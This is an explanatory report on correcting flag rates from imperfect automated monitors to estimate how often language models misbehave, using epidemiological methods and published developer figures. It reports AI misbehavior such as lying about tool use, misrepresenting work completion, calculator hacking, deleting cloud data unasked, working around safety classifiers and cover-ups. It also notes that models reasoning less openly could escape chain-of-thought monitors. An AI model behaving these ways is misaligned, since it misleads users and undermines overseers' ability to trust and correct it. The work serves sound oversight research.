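# Estimating true rates of rare model misbehavior from imperfect automated monitors

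## Why is the number of flags not the number of misbehaviors?

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want to know how often those models misbehave in ordinary use. A model may deceive a user about what it did with a tool, for example, or write something its developer forbids. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use a monitor, an automated classifier that reads each conversation and either flags it as misbehavior or passes it. The monitor is usually a second language model with written instructions. Dividing the number of flags by the number of conversations gives the rate of flags, which can differ from the rate of misbehavior because the monitor makes mistakes.

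Monitors flag some harmless conversations and miss some misbehavior, and these errors rarely cancel out. Epidemiologists face the same problem with screening tests, which return positive results for some healthy people and negative results for some infected ones. Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2012), in *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation*, therefore separate the "apparent" prevalence, the share of people who test positive, from the "true" prevalence, the share who are infected. For a monitor, the apparent prevalence is the flag rate, p, and the true prevalence is the true rate of misbehavior, θ. The gap between p and θ is often tolerable when misbehavior is common, but p can be many times θ when misbehavior occurs in only a few conversations per hundred thousand.

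### The quantity to estimate

A true rate means nothing until someone has fixed the behavior, the unit, the traffic and the period.

The definition of the behavior can change the measured rate by a factor of twenty or more. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The news site The Decoder reported that severe distortion of a user's picture of reality occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and milder forms of disempowerment potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. A transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with this potential, not confirmed cases of disempowerment.

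The unit of a rate is what its denominator counts, which can be responses, conversations, users, or agent runs (an agent run is one task that a model carries out by itself through a series of tool calls). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. These figures measure signs of a user's condition rather than model misbehavior, but the arithmetic is the same for both. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message because one message with such signs is enough to count the user, while all the user's other messages add to the message total.

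Changing the unit of counting also changes the monitor's error rates, so rates measured on one unit can't be applied directly to another. Suppose a monitor checks single responses, wrongly flags one clean response in a thousand, and flags a conversation if it flags any response in it. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1% of clean ten-response conversations, ten times the error rate per response.

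In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about the traffic and period they studied. They graded only the final assistant turn in ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and excluded business, API and employee traffic, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. The period matters because, in their data, rates often changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

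### Four outcomes

As a running example, suppose a developer has 1,000,000 conversations and 200 of them actually contain some misbehavior. The true rate θ is 0.0002, or 20 per 100,000. The monitor flags 80% of the bad conversations and one in a thousand of the clean ones.

Of the 200 bad conversations, the monitor flags 160 and misses 40. It also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the 999,800 clean conversations, which adds about 1,000 false flags.

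| | Misbehavior present | Misbehavior absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 1,000 (false positives) | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 998,800 (true negatives) | 998,840 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures of a monitor are ratios within this table.

- **Sensitivity** (Se), which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the probability that the monitor flags a unit that does contain the misbehavior. Here it is 160/200, or 0.80.
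- **Specificity** (Sp) is the probability that the monitor passes a clean unit: 998,800/999,800, or 0.999.
- The **false-positive rate** (f) is 1 − Sp, here 0.001.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged units that really contain the misbehavior: 160/1,160, or about 14%.
- **Youden's J** is Se + Sp − 1, here 0.799. A perfect monitor has a J of 1. A monitor that flags bad and clean units equally often has a J of 0, however many it flags.

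Sensitivity and specificity each use counts from only one column of the table, so they do not depend on the mix of bad and clean traffic. Precision uses counts from a row, across both columns, so it depends heavily on that mix.

The flag rate is 1,160 in a million, or 116 per 100,000. That is 5.8 times the true rate.

If people read all 1,160 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, 160 cases remain. That is 16 per 100,000, a fifth below the true rate, because the 40 missed cases are among the 998,840 conversations that nobody read. False alarms and missed cases both occur in real traffic. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran automatic detectors for users' hostility toward the model over 1.5 million user turns from a public collection of chats. The detectors flagged 3.00% of turns. A language model then checked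 samples of those flags, and adjusting for the precision it found lowered the rate to 0.90%. But when the researchers looked at 29 turns that the detectors had not flagged, 4 were missed cases of mistreatment in a broader sense. A sample of 29 is too small to establish a miss rate, but it shows that removing false flags does not account for missed cases.

### The flag-rate equation

The same bookkeeping works for any monitor. A flag can arise in two ways. Either the unit contains the misbehavior (probability θ) and the monitor catches it (probability Se), or the unit is clean (probability 1 − θ) and the monitor flags it anyway (probability f). Adding the two gives the expected flag rate:

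p = Se·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Speybroeck and colleagues state this for diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, use it for language models that grade other models' answers, where a "positive" is a correct answer instead of an offence. Collecting the terms in θ gives a form that is easier to read:

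p = f + J·θ

The flag rate, p, has a floor, f, even when the model never misbehaves, and it rises above that floor with slope J as misbehavior becomes more common. In the running example, the floor is 100 flags per 100,000 and misbehavior adds about 16. If the developer retrained the model and halved the true rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000, the flag rate would fall only from 116 to 108, which would look like noise on a dashboard.

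How wrong is p as an estimate of θ? Subtract θ from both sides of the flag-rate equation and divide by θ, and the relative bias comes out as

(p − θ)/θ = f/θ − (1 − Se + f)

The term in brackets hardly matters for rare behavior. It consists mainly of the miss rate, 1 − Se, and for any monitor with J above 0 it stays below 1, so missed cases can never push the flag rate down by more than 100%. The term f/θ has no such limit, and it doubles every time the true rate halves. With the running example's numbers, f/θ is 5 and the bracket is 0.201, so the flag rate exceeds the true rate by 480%. Here is the same monitor on behaviors of different frequency:

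| True rate per 100,000 | Flags per 100,000 | Flag rate ÷ true rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,090 | 0.81 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 899 | 0.90 | 89% |
| 100 | 180 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 20 | 116 | 5.8 | 14% |
| 2 | 102 | 51 | 1.6% |

When a behavior occurs in 10% of conversations, the monitor works well enough. It undercounts by 19%, almost entirely because it misses cases, and almost every flag is correct. Further down the table, the flag rate tracks the true rate less closely. Between the last two rows, misbehavior becomes ten times rarer, but the flag rate drops by only 12%.

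False positives and missed cases cancel out at some true rate between 100 and 1,000 per 100,000, so the flag count there matches the number of misbehaviors. Lee and colleagues give this rate as f/(1 − Se + f), which is about 0.5% for this monitor. The flag count is too low when the true rate is higher than this and too high when it is lower.

As misbehavior gets rarer, the count from a less careful monitor becomes misleading much sooner. Speybroeck and colleagues consider a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For an infection that 20% of people have, the apparent prevalence is 24%, an error that would be acceptable in many surveys. At 20 cases per 100,000, the same test would return positives for 10% of the population, about 500 times the true rate.

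A monitor can also undercount misbehavior by missing most of what it should catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge, deployed to check customer-transaction agents, that recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one comparison it flagged nothing. A flag rate of zero from such a monitor doesn't set an upper limit on the true rate, because a monitor with very low sensitivity would produce nearly the same flag rate for a clean system and a bad one.

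### Why good test scores are little comfort

Developers and researchers normally describe a monitor by a single headline score, and the common ones are close to useless at these rates.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the worst of these measures. The monitor in the running example is 99.90% accurate. A monitor that never flags anything would be 99.98% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 200 bad conversations. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the same problem for a 1% event, where always answering "no" is 99% accurate.

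A monitor's measured precision depends on how common misbehavior is in the test set. The running example's monitor would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half misbehavior, compared with 14% in deployment. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad unit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the true rate of misbehavior, and it averages over every possible flagging threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than a review team could handle. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors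 that read the log of an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of runs, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If its error rates stayed the same at 20 attacks per 100,000 runs, there would be about 1,240 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

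Even Youden's J, which by design does not depend on the true rate, can mislead here. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.899 and a false-positive rate of 10% has the same J as the monitor in the running example, but it would flag about 100,000 of the million conversations.

For rare behavior, the monitor's key property is the ratio Se/f, which is how many times more likely a bad unit is to be flagged than a clean one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent re-arrest, shows that for an event with a 1% base rate, this ratio must be at least 99 for at least half the flags to be correct. For a base rate θ, Se/f must be at least (1 − θ)/θ. At 20 per 100,000, that minimum is 4,999, but the running example's monitor has a ratio of only 800. To reach the minimum without losing sensitivity, it could falsely flag only about one in 6,250 clean conversations. OpenAI makes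 the same comparison in a footnote to its own estimates, noting that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Why the equation is hard to use

A developer who knew p, Se and f exactly could solve the flag-rate equation for θ (the Rogan-Gladen correction). In practice Se and f are estimates, often from very few cases. If people label 10,000 conversations drawn at random in the running example, they can expect to find two bad ones, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity well. They can also expect about ten false flags, a count compatible with anything from roughly 50 to 180 false flags per 100,000, when the quantity sought is 20. The error rates also change with what is being monitored. Fiedler had one judge model grade biology answers from two other models, and its J was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other.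 Abbasi and colleagues moved a detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7% by changing how many of the clean runs looked suspicious. The reference labels, the human judgments that stand in for the truth, contain errors too. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, though Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as ground truth. People who search for something also tend to miss more of it when it is rare, an effect that *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examines among data labelers.

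## What rates do AI developers publish today?

Developers publish most of their misbehavior rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and nearly all of these figures are flag rates. OpenAI publishes the most, and its fullest account is a study in which Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They sample carefully and are open about their mistakes, but they don't report their monitors' sensitivity or specificity.

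### Forecasting misbehavior before release

Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast was the share of these replies that a grader (their word for a monitor) flagged. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's replies to real users. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, with separate instructions for each kind of misbehavior.

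The sample contains about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories are forbidden content, such as sexual material or support for extremist causes. The other nine concern the model's conduct, mostly its honesty. A model "fabricates facts", for example, when it presents something as true although its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, indicates otherwise. These are the rates for nine of the categories, per 100,000 replies:

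| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
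| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Half of the 20 measured rates for GPT-5.4 are below 20 per 100,000, the true rate in the running example.

Williams and colleagues preregistered (filed publicly in advance) the hypothesis that simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change from the previous model, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Across 60 pairs of a category and a model, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that comes from differences between categories. Fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content whichever model is writing, so the previous model's rates are enough to predict that difference.

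When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13.

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Most of the error appears to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

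The team preregistered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on April 20, after GPT-5.4's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. Afterwards the team found two mistakes. One had made the rival forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes favored simulation. Correcting the first raised the p-value for simulation's advantage over the usual tests from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers say nobody should call the corrected result confirmatory.

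Measured rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, but the largest differences between models were bigger than the largest swings within a deployment. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during deployment, so some of the variation within a deployment may reflect real changes in behavior.

### The same grader on both sides

Williams and colleagues state that their rates are the outputs of fixed measurement procedures, which may be imperfect. Because the same grader produced the forecast and the production rate, agreement between the two is evidence that the simulation resembled production. It is not evidence that either number is close to the true rate. Write θ₁ for the true rate in the simulation and θ₂ for the true rate in production, and suppose that the grader makes errors at the same rates in both. The flag-rate equation then gives

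p₂ − p₁ = (f + J·θ₂) − (f + J·θ₁) = J·(θ₂ − θ₁)

The false-positive rate cancels out, and J shrinks the remaining difference. A useless grader, with a J of 0, would flag the same share of replies in both places, apart from chance variation, so the forecast would look perfect.

False alarms could account for the entire published rate in the rarest categories. GPT-5.2's extremism rate was 0.8 per 100,000, and a grader that wrongly flagged one clean reply in 100,000 would produce about that rate even if the model had never written anything extremist. People would have to label about 100,000 clean replies to expect to find one such error. The same false-positive rate would account for only 0.3% of GPT-5.4's published rate of fabricated facts.

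The published rates put a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate f, because a flag rate can't be lower than f except by chance. A grader that flags 4.6 replies per 100,000, for example, has an f of no more than about 4.6 per 100,000. In 15 of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's flag rate is below the running example's false-positive rate of 100 per 100,000, so these graders must be considerably more specific than that monitor. GPT-5's extremism rate was even lower, at 0.1 per 100,000. False alarms probably couldn't explain all of GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 if f were the same for every model, but f may differ because some models write more harmless replies that resemble extremism, such as a neutral summary of a manifesto. Those replies are the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

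None of this puts an upper limit on the number of missed cases. If the extremism grader catches half of what it should and raises no false alarms, GPT-5.4's measured rate of 4.6 per 100,000 implies a true rate of 9.2. The researchers raise a further concern about the nine conduct categories, where the graders often rely on the model's chain of thought to reveal what it intended. A model that reasons less openly would get a lower measured rate without behaving any better.

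A smaller problem is that, although the bar charts have error bars, the tables omit the number of flags and the exact number of replies behind each rate, which readers need to calculate an interval. One flag in 200,000 replies would be 0.5 per 100,000, so GPT-5's extremism rate of 0.1 can't come from the roughly 200,000 conversations listed for that model. Allowing for rounding, it requires at least about 670,000 replies.

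### One monitor with published error rates

OpenAI published error rates for a deception monitor in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. OpenAI ran the monitor on chains of thought from a large set of conversations meant to represent real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older reasoning model, and about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

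These two numbers allow a simple correction. Multiplying the flag rate by precision leaves only the correct flags, and dividing by recall adds the missed cases:

true rate ≈ flag rate × precision ÷ recall

This gives 4.8% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or 4.6%, for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking. False alarms and missed cases nearly cancel, so the published rates seem to need almost no correction.

That conclusion holds only if precision is the same in production as in the internal dataset, and precision changes with the share of conversations that are deceptive. OpenAI does not state that share for the dataset. If it was half, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false-positive rate of about 20% (0.84 × 0.19 ÷ 0.81), and the monitor would have flagged at least a fifth of production responses. It flagged far fewer, so either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or its clean conversations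 were harder to judge than those in production.

If the share was instead 5%, the implied false-positive rate is about 1%, and the flag-rate equation gives a true rate of 4.5% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The monitor's precision would be 79% on o3 but 51% on GPT-5 Thinking, because the newer model deceives less often while the false-positive rate stays the same. On these assumptions, OpenAI's training reduced deception by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.3 based on flag rates alone. The published error rates aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

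The rate also depends on how deception is defined. OpenAI's count mixes minor and serious cases. GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI adds that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite, so it is debatable whether they belong in the count.

Factual errors are more common than deception, and the model can make them without knowing that its claims are false. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses contain at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for o3. When errors are this common, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would barely change the measured rate.

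### Rates in later system cards

OpenAI began including forecasts for ordinary traffic in its system cards in 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues later revised the forecast to 36.5 and measured 63.4 in production, so the original estimate was less precise than its four decimal places suggested. These figures exclude the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, which can block a reply, so the company expects users to see fewer violations than forecast.

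OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000. This is about a seventh of the figure for GPT-5.4, but it doesn't show that harassment became rarer, because OpenAI had changed its simulation in the meantime. The changes were so large that OpenAI did not consider a fair check of its GPT-5.5 forecasts feasible. OpenAI also warns that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviors and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise, but it gives no number for either. Fabricated facts had the highest measured rate of any category in the GPT-5.4 study.

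OpenAI compares simulations of the new and old models to get around flaws in the simulation. In this comparison, forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Both rates still include false alarms, which make relative changes look smaller. If false alarms made up 0.03 percentage points of each rate, the true rate would have doubled, from 0.02% to 0.04%. OpenAI also reports that an October 2025 update cut undesired responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The real reduction was larger if those percentages come from a grader with a constant false-alarm rate, but smaller if the grader became worse at spotting bad responses after the update.

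People find systematic false alarms when they read what a grader has flagged. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's low score on a test for hateful content and found that the grader had flagged translations of text containing forbidden content, although OpenAI's policies allow such translations. OpenAI built the test from difficult prompts, so the frequency of the error there is little evidence of its frequency in ordinary traffic, but ChatGPT's users presumably ask for such translations too.

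The most useful recent numbers concern coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Each model produced the final turn of every task, and a monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (63 per 100,000 tasks) and 73 for Sol (135 per 100,000).

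OpenAI gives the counts, so readers can calculate 95% intervals, which are roughly 43 to 88 per 100,000 for Astra and 106 to 169 for Sol. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. A change in the monitor's sensitivity is harder to rule out, because the monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 37%, the number of flags would have roughly halved with no change in behavior. Behavior probably did improve, though by an uncertain amount, since the monitor also sees the agent's actions, and Astra caused fewer harmful outcomes than Sol in separate tests set in simulated workplaces (3.4% against 18.8%).

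When misbehavior is very rare, all of a monitor's flags can be false positives. Severity level 4, which covers misbehavior that forms part of a broader plan, is an example. Neither model received a level-4 flag in this comparison, and OpenAI states that only false positives and artificial cases written to test the monitor have ever triggered one. A chart of level-4 flags on real work would therefore have shown only the monitor's errors.

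The main sources differ in what they disclose alongside their rates:

| Source | Monitor's error rates | Sampling uncertainty | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Precision 81%, recall 84%, on an internal dataset | Not stated for the overall rates | "Representative" conversations, number not given |
| Williams and colleagues | None | Error bars in charts, no intervals in tables | Uniform sample, with exclusions listed |
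| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | A warning in words | Significance tests and noise bands | Uniform sample of text-only chats from consenting users |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | None for the flags above | Counts given, so readers can compute it | Staff coding tasks that OpenAI could reconstruct |

### How much traffic the monitors cover

Even a perfect monitor measures only the traffic that passes through it. OpenAI has said that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, and that people review the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The missing 0.1% comes mainly from custom and local setups, so it is not a random sample, but it is too small to distort the total much. If 20 of every 100,000 monitored runs contained misbehavior, 20 of the about 100 unmonitored runs would also have to contain it to double the number of cases. Human review does not increase coverage, since people read only runs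 that the monitor has already flagged.

OpenAI now also monitors all outside customer use of Astra where the model can operate tools. But the rates above come from its own staff's tasks, and OpenAI cautions against treating them as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

Coverage is a bigger limitation for the ChatGPT rates. Besides the business and API traffic mentioned earlier, Williams and colleagues left out conversations from users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use them to improve its models. They do not say how large the omitted share is. If it were half of all traffic and had twice the published misbehavior rate, the overall rate would be 1.5 times the published one.

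Other developers publish fewer comparable figures. Anthropic's figures for conversations that might disempower users, described earlier, are an exception. Anthropic mostly uses words rather than numbers to describe what its internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found. It reports "rare" cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and "very rare" cases involving helper agents that the model launched. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring reportedly found cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. A flag rate that low would mean the monitor almost never raises false alarms for cover-ups, but the number it misses would remain unknown. Google and the other large developers do not appear to have published comparable rates for ordinary traffic.

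Outside researchers can't read private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had each of three newer models rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. For the categories about the model's conduct, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when it could not, a difference that may be due to chance. All of these errors are measured against OpenAI's own production flag rates, so even a perfect match would reproduce the grader's false alarms and missed cases.

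## How does the Rogan-Gladen correction work, and when does it fail?

The Rogan-Gladen correction is the flag-rate equation solved for the true rate. Since p = f + (Se − f)·θ, subtracting f from both sides and dividing by Se − f gives

θ = (p − f)/(Se − f)

The numerator subtracts the flags the monitor would raise even if the model never misbehaved. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for missed cases. In the running example, the flag rate is 116 per 100,000 and the false-positive rate is 100 per 100,000, which leaves 16. Dividing by the denominator, 0.799, gives the true rate of 20 per 100,000.

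The physician Walter Rogan and the biostatistician Beth Gladen published the formula in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) also cites an earlier discussion of it, a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass. Medical papers usually write the formula in an equivalent form that uses specificity, (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1). The denominator is Youden's J.

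The correction is undefined for a monitor with a J of 0, because it would require dividing by zero (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

### What the correction assumes

The algebra is exact, so any error in the result comes from the numbers that go into it. Se and f must be the monitor's average rates on the traffic being measured. Suppose that 5% of the traffic is fictional role-play, where the monitor wrongly flags 1,050 of every 100,000 clean conversations, and that it wrongly flags only 50 per 100,000 elsewhere. The average is then 100 per 100,000, as in the running example. A validation sample with 4% role-play would give an f of 90 instead, and the corrected rate would be 32.5 per 100,000 instead of 20. With 6% role-play, the corrected rate would be 7.5. Labelling more conversations from the same skewed source would not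 fix the error.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest makes a daily estimate of the share of views that go to forbidden content, using a language model as the labeller. Popular posts count for more in that share, so the labeller's error rates need the same weighting, and a validation set chosen for convenience will give the wrong rates. Pinterest therefore draws its validation sample with the same probabilities as the main sample.

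The correction does not require misbehavior to be equally common in the validation sample and in the traffic, which is Lee and colleagues' main argument for using it. They simulated a judge with fixed error rates and a true rate of 50%, then varied the rate in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but three alternatives did not, including the basic prediction-powered estimate, which adds the judge's average error on the labelled sample to its raw score.

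This helps with rare misbehavior because a developer can collect bad conversations wherever it finds them and measure sensitivity on those. But the collected cases must be as hard to detect as the ones in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's errors may also depend on factors such as a response's length or style, and suggest estimating error rates separately for each group of responses.

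### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice, a developer estimates p from the monitored traffic, and Se and f from labelled conversations. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) proves that, as all of these samples grow, the corrected estimate converges on the true rate and its errors approach a normal distribution. How large the samples have to be is an open question.

The standard tool for this is the delta method, which treats each input's error as small and multiplies it by the slope of the formula with respect to that input. The slopes are:

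- 1/J for the flag rate p
- −(1 − θ)/J for the false-positive rate f
- −θ/J for the sensitivity Se

Each input is a proportion, so its variance is the proportion times one minus itself, divided by the sample size. Suppose the monitor has read n conversations and people have labelled m₀ clean ones and m₁ bad ones. If the samples are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is the sum of the three variances, each times its squared slope:

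Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Edwards and colleagues give the same formula and trace it to the 1978 paper.

When misbehavior is rare, 1 − θ is almost 1, so an error in f changes the corrected rate by about 1/J times the error. An error in Se is also multiplied by θ, so it has much less effect. If the developer in the running example believed that Se was 0.7 instead of 0.8, the corrected rate would be 22.9 per 100,000 instead of 20. A 10% error in f would shift the corrected rate more than four times as far.

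The J² in the denominator makes estimates from weak monitors very imprecise, since halving J quadruples the variance. Fiedler reports a judge whose J was only 0.09 on one model's biology answers, and the interval around the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

The obvious 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work well. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million surveys with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Rogan and Gladen's own interval contained it well under 95% of the time, as did three older methods that treat Se and Sp as known exactly. These intervals were short, which made the estimates look more certain than they were.

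An interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed in 2014 came close to 95%, about as close as a Bayesian one. It starts by adding imaginary observations to the data: one correct and one incorrect verdict in each of the two labelled groups, and about 1.92 flags and 1.92 passes in the monitored traffic. This keeps an error rate from being estimated at exactly zero just because the sample was small. Everything else uses these adjusted figures. The interval is

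θ + d ± 1.96·√Var(θ), with d = 2·1.96²·[ θ·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − θ)·f(1 − f)/m₀ ]

and the last step is to cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The term d is a small shift of the center.

Suppose people in the running example have labelled 10,000 clean conversations, of which the monitor flagged 10, and 100 bad ones, of which it flagged 80. The Lang-Reiczigel interval then runs from 0 to 90 per 100,000. Even the imaginary observations matter here, because adding one imaginary false alarm to the ten observed lowers the center from 20 to about 8 per 100,000.

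Flor and colleagues' simulations provide little evidence about how the interval performs at such low rates. They drew the true rate for each of 1,000 combinations of settings uniformly between 0 and 100%, so the expected number of combinations with a true rate below 20 per 100,000 was 0.2. Each simulated survey also tested at most 2,000 people.

### Lee and colleagues' method for language-model judges

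Lee and colleagues, who first posted their paper in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, brought the correction and the Lang-Reiczigel interval to language-model judges. Their main addition is a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between good and bad responses. In this report's terms, where a positive is a misbehavior, the interval is shortest when

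m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)·√(f/(1 − Se))

A developer doesn't know f and Se beforehand, so the method starts with a pilot of, say, ten labels of each type, uses it to estimate both error rates, and allocates the rest of the budget based on those estimates.

For the running example, the rule gives about 61 clean conversations for every bad one. The rule uses an approximation for good judges that substitutes p for θ, and here p is 5.8 times θ. Minimizing the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 395 to 1. The difference barely matters, because the rule's ratio raises the variance by only about 1%, and with either ratio nearly the whole budget goes to measuring f. However, a pilot of ten clean conversations is too small to be useful at this false-positive rate, because 99% of the time it would contain no false alarm.

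In simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70%, 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates. The adaptive split gave shorter intervals than an even one. The simulations tested true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, so they included none between 0 and 5%. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The interval contained the real win rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six models. It was 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be narrow enough for a win rate but is about a thousand times the rate in the running example.

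#### Would it be better to skip the monitor?

Anyone who has the labels to measure a judge's error rates could instead use people to grade a random sample and simply count. Lee and colleagues work out which is more precise for the same number of human labels, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited responses for free. With many labels, the corrected judge has the lower variance when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ)·f(1 − f) + θ·Se(1 − Se) ] / J²

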